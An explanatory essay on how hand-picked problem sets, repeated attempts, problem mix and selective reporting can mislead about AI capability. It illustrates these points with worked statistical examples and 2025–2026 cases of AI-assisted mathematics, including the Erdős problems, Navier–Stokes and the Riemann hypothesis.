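# How hand-picked problem sets can mislead about AI capability

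## What a set of solved problems can show

People often judge an AI system by the problems it has solved. Sometimes these come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as a fifteen-question mathematics contest with one point for each right answer. Sometimes they are *open problems*, questions with no known published answer. Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, was an open problem until a model settled it in August 2026. In either case, somebody chose the problems, and the choice affects how capable the model looks.

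On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an unreleased model had produced new results on ten problems, all open for at least a decade. A mathematician can't tell from ten correct solutions alone how likely the model is to solve an eleventh problem. They would also need to know how many other problems OpenAI had tried without success, a number the company did not give, and how closely the eleventh problem resembles the ten.

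### Existence claims and success rates

An *existence claim* is a claim that a model has solved at least one problem of some kind, such as a conjecture that had stumped specialists for ten years. A *success rate* is the share of attempted problems that a model solves under stated conditions. A model that gets one try at each of 200 problems and solves 30 has a success rate of 15 percent. The *denominator* is the number of problems attempted, including the failures, which in this example is 200.

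One success proves that a model can solve at least one problem of a given kind, however many others it fails to solve. But each failure lowers its success rate. If OpenAI tried only the ten problems its model solved in August, the success rate was 100 percent, but if it tried 4,000, the rate was 0.25 percent.

Mathematics shows the difference unusually clearly because a computer can check the solution. In the programming language Lean, a human or machine writes out a proof in formal terms, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from what came before. OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten August results, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) noted that they left no step unproven. The proofs establish that the results are correct, but they give no information about how the problems were chosen.

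Hand-picked successes can still show that a model is able to solve certain problems, because selection cannot produce a correct proof of an open problem from a model that is unable to find one. For some purposes, a single success is all that matters. One working attack breaks a cipher, however many attacks failed before it. But a set of solved problems does not show how often the model succeeds. Suppose a developer reports ten verified solutions from a list of 600 open problems. This shows that the model can solve at least 1.7 percent of the list. Its success rate could be anywhere from 1.7 percent, if the developer tried every problem, to 100 percent, if the developer tried only those ten. Readers cannot calculate the rate without knowing how many problems the developer tried.

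Those numbers are close to a real case. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, which are now often used to test AI. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) drew attention to a record in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven logged AI models' failures on open problems as well as their successes. Tao estimated the true success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent. Just over 600 of them were open at the time, so that rate would yield roughly six to twelve solutions, enough for an announcement of ten. Models have improved so much since January that the rate is out of date, but a low success rate across hundreds of problems can still produce a list that long.

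Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes the same distinction in explaining why it built a benchmark of unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* describes the best results so far as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics, and adds that it is hard to tell how common such results are among problems of significant interest. On this view, a fixed set of problems can provide a rough total against which to count successes.

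### Which problems the rate describes

A success rate can be hard to interpret even when the number of attempted problems is known. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems and stated that it had given the model about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) combines these figures into a rate of about 9 percent. It also reports OpenAI's own breakdown of the 372 results, of which 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent were solutions of special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6 percent. The paper also mentions a 45 percent rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Readers can't compare the 45 and 9 percent rates, or apply either to a new problem, without knowing which problems each one covers.

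In survey statistics, the *target population* is the whole set that someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every unsolved problem that Erdős posed. The *sampling frame* is the actual list from which a tester draws problems. For Erdős's problems, the natural frame is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, when Epoch AI drew on it for a second benchmark in 2026. A frame rarely matches its population exactly. "Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as open.

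A *curated set* is a set of problems that somebody picks by judgement. Bloom picked 68 of the unsolved problems for Epoch AI's benchmark. According to Epoch AI, one condition was that a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI calls the approach "highly subjective". A *random sample* is picked by chance, with a known probability for each problem. For example, a computer could draw 68 of the 652 unsolved problems at random, giving each about a one-in-ten chance of inclusion.

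A model's score on the random sample of 68 problems estimates its score on all 652, with a calculable margin of error. Its score on Bloom's 68 shows how well it does on problems that Bloom thinks important. That may well be more interesting, but it can't be used to estimate the model's score on the other 584.

### Where selection enters

A problem set reflects the interests of whoever picks the problems. Much of AI's record in research mathematics concerns questions that one man, Paul Erdős, found interesting, and Quanta Magazine counted solutions to three more Erdős problems among the ten August results. Lists of problems also favour questions that can be stated precisely and have a definite answer. Senén Barro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* that machines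 generally solve well-defined problems whose proofs may share elements with existing proofs. He said that inventing new concepts and theoretical frameworks is quite another matter. A list of well-defined problems is a poor test of whether models can do that.

The developer then decides which of the available problems to attempt, and how often. It may skip those that look hopeless, and it may run the model on one problem repeatedly until something works. A list of successes doesn't show whether a problem took one run or fifty. Cost figures can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI estimated that the tokens (the units of text by which it bills) needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Barro compared this to a lottery winner who reports winning 20,000 euros with a 20-euro ticket, which would be misleading if the winner had bought 5,000 euros' worth of tickets. Barro said the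 proofs are correct and no less valuable for this, but that obtaining them cost a different amount from OpenAI's estimate.

Next, someone decides what to publish. *Reporting bias* is the distortion that arises when people publish successes more often than failures. Tao's explanation is that a person or company whose AI tool makes no real progress on a problem has little reason to tell anyone. OpenAI described the August results as "a selection", and the same day the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many problems had used up money without being solved.

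Developers can easily fix this, since they know what they tried. In late September an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). *Responsible Release* asks any laboratory that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's October release followed a week later. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* the company wrote that it had drawn on the group's recommendations, and it published statistics on the number of problems attempted. It may have disclosed the figure of 4,000 because mathematicians had asked for this kind of information.

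Readers make the last selection through what they remember and share, even when the number of attempts is published. Tao observed that failures are less likely to go viral even when someone reports them. Press coverage of the October release is a small example. Neither TechSpot's headline, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), nor The Express Tribune's, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), mentioned the 4,000 attempts, though both outlets gave the number elsewhere. Someone who remembers only the TechSpot headline will remember the number of papers, which is almost twice the number of problems.

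These four points are worth keeping separate because fixing one does not fix the others. A developer that publishes every attempt may still have picked problems that suited its model, and results from a random sample of problems are still misleading if only the successes are published.

### Why uneven ability makes the choice matter

If a model solves 30 percent of the problems of every kind, its expected score is 30 percent on any mix of algebra and geometry, or of famous and obscure problems. If a model solves 90 percent of one kind and 2 percent of another, its expected score can fall anywhere between those figures depending on the mix, so whoever chooses the problems largely determines the score. To describe such a model properly, one needs its *ability profile*, the list of its success rates by kind of task.

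Real models have uneven abilities. The boundary between the tasks a model can and cannot do, called the *jagged capability frontier*, does not follow what people find easy or hard. The phrase goes back to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), still described performance as "jagged", with leading systems reaching gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions while failing at some tasks that looked simple.

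Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a way to measure how uneven a model's performance is across tasks, relative to people, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. This gives the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. They cap this number at a limit such as three in either direction so that one extreme result cannot dominate the rest. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these numbers across all the tasks.

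Morris and colleagues give a worked example using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and two tests. On the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.2, or 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41 percent, or 1.02 standard deviations below the average. A tester who used only the contest would have placed the model in roughly the top 3 percent of its human comparison group, while one who used only the puzzles would have placed it in the bottom 16 percent. The index comes to 1.50. For the later Gemini 3 Pro it is 0.91, mainly because that model did much better on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and they offer the figures only to illustrate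 the method.

A model with an index of zero counts as "smooth", meaning that it may be better or worse than people, but by the same amount on every task. This is a weaker condition than solving 30 percent of everything, since a smooth model would still score lower on problems that people find harder, and a tester could still make it look better by choosing easy ones. But readers could correct for that by judging how hard the problems are for people. They can't do this reliably with a jagged model, because a problem's difficulty for people is no longer a reliable guide to its difficulty for the model. If a jagged model solves a famous conjecture, readers can therefore be much less confident about how it will do on the next problem, even one that looks easier, than they could be about a person who had found the same solution.

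It is also unclear where the boundary lies between problems AI can solve and problems it can't. In September 2026, Tao (2026) wrote that AI tools had flattened the landscape of difficulty in many areas of mathematics, yet there was no clear frontier between "AI-feasible" problems and "AI-hard" ones, which certainly still exist. Tao attributed this partly to how quickly the technology changes, and said AI companies made it worse by refusing to disclose their negative results. Solved problems are all on one side of the boundary, so locating it also requires knowing where AI failed.

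## How selection changes a score

A tester who counts every failure can still end up with a misleading score, because the score depends on how many problems of each kind the test contains. In statistics, a *stratum* is a group of similar problems within the target population, such as one field or one level of difficulty. If a share t₁ of the test comes from the first stratum, and the model solves a share r₁ of the problems there, its expected score is

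score = t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + t₃r₃ + …

with one term for each stratum. The figure people usually want replaces each stratum's share of the test with its share of the target population, p₁, p₂ and so on:

population rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

A model's test score matches its success rate across the wider population of problems if the test has the same mix of problem types. If the mix differs, the two figures can be far apart, unless the model solves every type equally often.

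### Two models, three mixes of problems

Suppose a population of 1,000 problems contains 600 that require a construction (an explicit object with certain properties), 300 that can be solved with standard techniques and 100 that need new theory. Model A solves 30 percent of the constructions, 10 percent of the standard problems and 1 percent of the theory problems. Model B solves 10, 15 and 12 percent of these types, respectively. A solves 180 + 30 + 1 = 211 problems overall, or 21.1 percent, and B solves 60 + 45 + 12 = 117, or 11.7 percent.

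Now suppose that one tester builds a test mostly from constructions and another builds one mostly from theory problems.

| | Constructions | Standard techniques | New theory | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 60% | 30% | 10% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Construction-heavy test | 80% | 15% | 5% | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Theory-heavy test | 5% | 15% | 80% | 3.8% | 12.4% |

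On the construction-heavy test, A scores 0.80 × 30 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 1, or about 25.6 percent, which is more than twice B's score. On the theory-heavy test, B's score is more than three times A's. The models are the same on both tests, and neither tester has hidden a failure. If standard problems stay at 15 percent of the test, A scores higher than B whenever constructions make up more than about 33 percent of it.

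Real rankings shift in the same way. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and ran 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a selection of them. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 29.5 percent changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The mix of subjects also differs between tests that people use to measure general ability. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half of those in MMLU.

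*BenchScope* (2026) tried 10,000 random sets of weights on a ranking that combines six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38 percent of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once, partly because the leading models had close scores. Dropping one largely redundant benchmark moved the leader to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

### Correcting the mix

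If a tester publishes the success rate for each stratum, anyone can correct for the mix by multiplying each rate by the stratum's share of the population and adding the results. Model A's rates on the theory-heavy test give 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 21.1 percent, which is correct. In practice the estimate may be very rough. A theory-heavy test of 100 problems has only five constructions, so solving one more raises A's construction rate by 20 points. Since constructions are 60 percent of the population, the corrected score rises by 12 points.

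Reweighting cannot recover a model's exact score if the test has no problems from some stratum. If a test leaves out the theory problems, model A's corrected score is between 21 percent, if it solves none of the missing problems, and 31 percent, if it solves them all. B's is between 10.5 and 20.5 percent, so A is ahead in every case. But if the test leaves out the constructions, A's score could be anywhere from 3.1 to 63.1 percent and B's from 5.7 to 65.7 percent, so either model could be ahead.

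Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as recommending products and predicting links in databases. Seven of them excluded between 20 and 99.97 percent of the population they were drawn from. Li points out that reweighting the items a benchmark kept cannot account for items that its rules were certain to exclude.

It is still possible to calculate how different the excluded items would have to be to reverse a ranking. If a test leaves out a share W of the population, the true gap between two models is

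(1 − W) × (gap on the kept items) + W × (gap on the excluded items).

The ranking therefore reverses if the leader's margin is lower on the excluded items than on the kept ones by more than the measured gap divided by W. Without the constructions, B leads A by 14.25 percent to 7.75 percent, a gap of 6.5 points. With W at 0.6, the break-even drop is 10.8 points. A leads by 20 points on the constructions, so B's margin drops by 26.5 points and the ranking reverses. The break-even drop can be calculated without data on the excluded items, but checking whether the actual drop exceeds it requires that data.

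Li checked whether selection changed how models ranked on one benchmark, WN18RR, in which models predict missing links between word meanings. WN18RR covers 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings in its target population. When Li added the other meanings as possible answers, the order reversed in only one of 15 pairs of models, and that reversal did not appear on another common measure of accuracy. So a benchmark can leave out most of its population and still rank most models correctly, though nobody could have known this from the benchmark alone.

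Reweighting also can't correct for choices made within a stratum. Suppose 200 of the 600 constructions resemble published ones, and model A solves 70 percent of those and 10 percent of the other 400. Its average is 30 percent, as before. A tester who picks only from the 200 will record a rate of 70 percent for constructions, and reweighting will give A a score of 45.1 percent instead of 21.1. Readers couldn't detect the error from the published rates.

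Another approach is to put an upper limit on the error. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures the mismatch between a test and its target by how much of the test would have to move along a scale of difficulty, and how far, for the two to match. It proves that this distance limits how much the test can distort the gap between two models. But the distance depends only on difficulty, so an algebra test and a geometry test with equally hard problems would count as a perfect match, even for a model that is good at one and bad at the other.

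### Keeping only the failures

Some testers build a test from items that a model has already failed. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 500 easier items and a 10 percent chance of solving each of 500 harder ones, so its true average is 50 percent. A tester runs the model once and keeps the items it fails, which on average are 50 of the easier items and 450 of the harder ones. On a retest, the model solves about 45 of the 50 and 45 of the 450, for a score of 90 out of 500, or 18 percent.

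The model scored zero on those 500 items in the first run because the tester chose only items it had failed. The rise to 18 percent is an example of *regression to the mean*. Selecting extreme results partly selects for luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The model failed 50 easier items by bad luck the first time and solved most of them the second time. The same thing happens in reverse if the tester keeps only the items the model solved. Its score on those items will fall from 100 percent to about 82 percent on a retest.

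A developer who rewrites a model's instructions and reruns the items it failed will see it solve about 18 percent of them, even if the new instructions make no difference, and can easily mistake this for progress. To find out whether the new instructions help, the developer has to rerun the same items with the old instructions too.

The retest score remains well below 50 percent because the kept items are harder for this model. The expected score is m − v/(1 − m), where m is the model's average chance of solving an item and v is the variance of that chance across items. Here m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, so the expected score is 0.18. If the model had a 50 percent chance on every item, v would be zero and the expected retest score would be 50 percent, because every failure would have been bad luck. For a given average, this kind of selection lowers a model's score more when its chance of success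 varies more across items.

Items that are hard for one model may be easy for another. A second model with the opposite strengths scores 10 percent on the first 500 items and 90 percent on the rest, so it also averages 50 percent. On a test made up of the items that the first model failed, the first model scores 18 percent and the second scores 82 percent, although the two are equally good overall.

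A model related to the one used for filtering may share its disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports no case in which a model's rank improved when researchers filtered the test with a model built on the same base. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this kind of filtering can also leave a stratum empty by removing every item that tests a skill the filtering model has mastered.

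Using a panel of models to select questions spreads the effect across the panel but doesn't remove it. Suppose a benchmark keeps the questions that fewer than two of four models answer correctly. If exactly one of three models gets a question right, the benchmark keeps it only when the fourth gets it wrong. Li proves that a model's own vote on which questions to keep therefore can't raise its score, as long as the test scores the same answers that were used to select the questions.

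### Repeated attempts

Developers often let a model try a problem many times. If each try independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5 percent, that chance is 40 percent after ten tries and 92 percent after fifty. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries *pass@k*. A developer who reports pass@50 as if it were an ordinary success rate makes the model look far more reliable than it is.

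The average success rate on a single try does not determine pass@k. Model A solves an average of 1 percent of the 100 theory problems on a single try. If it has a 1 percent chance on each problem, a hundred tries per problem will solve about 63 of them. If it always solves one problem and can never solve the other 99, a hundred tries per problem will still solve only one.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k for a problem from recorded tries. One takes every possible group of k tries from the record and finds the share that contain at least one success. With b tries and s successes, this is

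1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of b. Two successes in ten tries give an estimate of 78 percent for pass@5. The method needs at least k recorded tries, so ten tries can't show directly what a thousand would achieve.

The value of a high pass@k depends on whether someone can recognise the successful attempt. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can pick out one correct proof from fifty attempts, so the other 49 cost only money. A person who gets fifty different answers to a medical question may not be able to tell which one is right, so having a correct answer among them helps little.

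Picking the best of several runs of a whole test is harder to justify. On a test with 50 of the easier items and 50 of the harder ones from the example above, the model averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or between 54 and 55 percent. If a rival developer runs an equally good model once, its expected score is 50 percent, and readers will see a lead that doesn't exist. This is regression to the mean again, since the winning model's expected score on its next run is still 50 percent. The same happens when a developer tries ten versions of the instructions and reports the best score. *evalci* (2026) notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

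### How precise a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates a score's margin of error by treating the test questions as random draws from a much larger set that nobody sees in full. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error due to chance. For questions with right or wrong answers, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If model A scores 21 percent on a random sample of 100 problems, the standard error is about 4 points and the interval runs from 13 to 29 percent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many problems.

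This interval accounts only for chance in which problems are drawn. On a theory-heavy test of 100 problems, A would score about 3.8 percent, with an interval from roughly 0 to 7.5 percent, far below its true rate of 21.1 percent. A larger test with the same mix would narrow the interval around the same wrong score.

Running the same questions again reduces only part of the error in a score. Miller divides the error into a part that comes from which questions are on the test and a part from the model's varying answers to them. For a random sample of 100 from the easier and harder items above, the standard error is 5 points. The choice of questions contributes 4 points and the varying answers contribute 3, which combine as 4² + 3² = 5². Averaging over many runs removes the 3 points from varying answers, but reducing the other 4 requires more questions.

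To compare two models, Miller recommends giving them the same questions and looking at the difference on each one. If the same questions are hard for both models, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores but changes the gap between them little. This may not work for uneven models. For the two models with opposite strengths, a sample with too many of the first kind of item raises one score and lowers the other. The standard error of the gap on 100 questions is then about 9 points, while treating the two scores as unrelated would give about 7.

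Related problems provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula gave. The 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as a thousand unrelated ones would. Likewise, if ten open conjectures are variants of one another and a single trick settles them all, solving all ten is closer to one success than to ten.

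The simple formula breaks down when a model solves nothing, because it gives a standard error of zero. A tester can instead calculate an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees n failures and no successes can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. This upper bound is about 6 percent after 50 failures and about 1 percent after 300.

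The rule holds only if the problems are a random sample of the population in question. Suppose model A solves 21.1 percent of the whole population, and a sceptic gives it 50 of the theory problems. It has about a 60 percent chance of failing all of them, and if it does, the sceptic might conclude that it solves less than 6 percent of problems. That bound applies to theory problems if the sceptic drew the 50 at random from them, but not if the sceptic picked the ones that looked hardest. The problems must also be unrelated. Fifty failures on five groups of near-identical problems amount to about five independent failures, which raises the bound to about 45 percent.

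### Gans's model of benchmarks and real use

People who use a model usually have a different mix of tasks from the benchmark's. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) worked out what this could mean for deciding whether to adopt an AI system. Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between neighboring known answers. The true answers follow a random path between those points, so the system's estimates are worst in the middle of a gap. The average squared error over a gap is proportional to the gap's length.

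Gans then assumes that a benchmark tests every gap equally often, while users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. A gap four times as long as another therefore contains four times as many of the users' tasks but gets the same share of the benchmark. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who crosses the bridge walks 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones. Averaged over the distance walked, the span length is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

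In Gans's model, users' average error equals the benchmark's average error multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. In the bridge example, CV is 3/5, so the factor is 1.36, which is the ratio of 6.8 to 5. If the known points are evenly spaced, the factor is 1 and the benchmark is accurate. In the base case, the points fall at random and CV is 1, so users' average error is twice the benchmark's. Adding more points at random improves the system by shrinking the gaps, but the factor is still two.

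This could lead organisations to adopt a system too early. Suppose a company adopts it as soon as the benchmark error falls below the highest level at which the system is worth using. In the base case, its workers lose on average whenever the benchmark error is between half that level and that level. Gans assumes here that workers can't tell which tasks are risky. If they could, they would use the system only where it is reliable and benefit even at a higher average error.

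Under the same model, developers who aim for a high benchmark score may improve the wrong things. A new known point lowers the benchmark error by the same amount wherever they put it. But the benefit to users of splitting a gap in half grows with the square of the gap's length, so users gain most when developers work on the system's worst area.

These results depend heavily on which tasks users bring. Gans derives the factor of two from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a real system, and notes that the exact formula may not hold when tasks differ in more than one way. People may mostly bring tasks that a system handles well, because those tasks are common in its training data or because they have learned to avoid the others. A benchmark that gives every kind of task equal weight would then make the system look worse than it is in use. A retitled version of the paper, *Artificial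 Jagged Intelligence* (2026), states that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Gans recommends that providers publish scores by type of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. The model leaves out repeated attempts and selective publication, so their effects would come on top of the discrepancy that Gans describes.

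## Reports of individually solved problems

Correcting a score for its mix of problems requires a success rate for each kind of problem. Most announcements about AI and mathematics give no such rates and describe only one or a few solved problems. They resemble case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes a single patient who recovered after an unusual treatment. Such a report shows that recovery is possible, but to learn more, a reader needs to know why the doctor chose this patient and what happened to the others. Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI developers and mathematicians announced six notable sets of results. They disclosed very different amounts about how they chose the problems, what failed, what the work cost and how much people helped.

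### Old solutions and new proofs

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the Erdős problems website and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026), Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

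Choosing problems that look too easy to be open makes sense for a literature search, because someone may well have solved them already. But the ten successes are no evidence that the model could prove anything new. OpenAI researchers had said that a GPT model "found" a solution, which The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* (2026) called technically true. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the website's "solved" column. Most of these solutions came from literature searches like Sawhney's, so the figure greatly overstates the number of new proofs. Google's Gemini, for example, settled problem 1089 by finding an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

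In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable model, produced a new proof of a tightened version of problem 728. Another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and fixed some minor errors. Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. The Decoder's account omits the cost and the number of other problems people had tried with the same tools.

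### Why "open for 50 years" is a poor measure of difficulty

Tao published several warnings about such results on a web page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. If a model solves a problem that Erdős posed 50 years ago, people may never have seriously tried to solve it before.

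A long-open problem looks harder the more serious attempts at it have failed. Suppose a serious attempt on a moderately difficult problem has a one-in-ten chance of success. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that nobody has solved it is about half a percent, so a problem still open after that many is probably much harder. After only one attempt, the chance is 90 percent, however many years have passed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a solution to one of the more obscure Erdős problems often goes unnoticed and is rarely worth submitting to a journal. Mathematicians therefore have little reason to make the attempts that would show whether such a problem is hard.

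Tao also noticed that solutions tended to be simpler when AI had done more of the work, and attributed this partly to selection. It costs little to run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems, some of which have straightforward solutions. Harder problems still needed a person to plan the overall strategy while the model handled key calculations or parts of the proof.

Suppose a list has 600 open problems, of which 12 have short solutions that nobody has looked for. An autonomous system that tries all 600 will mostly report solutions to those 12. A mathematician who works with the same model will choose a problem that interests them, most likely one of the other 588. The autonomous solutions will then be simpler on average, but this doesn't show how hard a problem the system could solve if it had months to work on one.

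### From one conjecture to ten results

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Futurism, the company said this was the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". OpenAI later wrote that the disproof came up while it was evaluating an unreleased model. This suggests that the model was given other problems too, though OpenAI's remark doesn't give the number. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, said that "the frontiers of knowledge are very spiky" and predicted more cases in which AI reveals unexpected connections, according to Best AI Tools' *OpenAI model solves decades old geometry problem using unexpected mathematical approach* (2026). If Bloom is right, some famous problems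 remain open because nobody has linked two distant fields, and a model trained on both may solve them more easily than their reputation suggests.

OpenAI employees disclosed slightly more about the ten results of 1 August than the announcement did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Brown didn't say how many other problems it had tried, but he added that it hadn't spent much on each problem. OpenAI's $2,000 estimate used the token prices of Sol, an earlier model, and left out the cost of developing the new one. People also helped write the manuscripts, though OpenAI credited the model with the arguments.

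OpenAI didn't report whether its older models could have solved the same problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the ten problems to the company's model Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five of them within 24 hours. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have run Sol on the problems with a similar budget. A list of one model's successes favours that model in any comparison, just as a test made up of its failures counts against it. Without a comparison, readers could easily credit the new model with an ability that existing models already had.

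But five out of ten isn't Fable's success rate on open problems either. Alpöge knew that another model had solved all ten, and Mowshowitz notes that Fable and Sol succeed less often when people try them on other unsolved problems. Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years of graduate school on quantum parallel repetition, had tried GPT-5.5 about a month earlier on the open question in that area, which was one of the ten, and it made little progress.

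### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a *singularity*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, and six were open at the start of September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which settles the prize problem.

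OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company chose the problem. After hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, its researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, a few other high-impact problems and a group of "easier" ones. One of the easier problems was the Navier–Stokes question applied to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents (copies of the model that work with tools and exchange messages) solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began.

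The company also said that the agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI's own costs for the internal model may differ. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, more than 3,000 times the stated cost of all ten August results.

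OpenAI moved agents away from the other five Millennium problems as soon as one looked more promising. Those five didn't get the same effort, so this result shouldn't be read as a success rate of one in six. The researchers also steered the work by telling some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof, passing useful ideas between groups, and switching to a further-trained version of the model partway through. OpenAI says its later prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results.

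The rumours may also have helped. OpenAI later realised that they were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison asked whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars to publish one first. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely and notes that the proofs differ significantly.

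### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. A mathematician at the University of Waterloo was among those who checked it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written proof checker found no errors.

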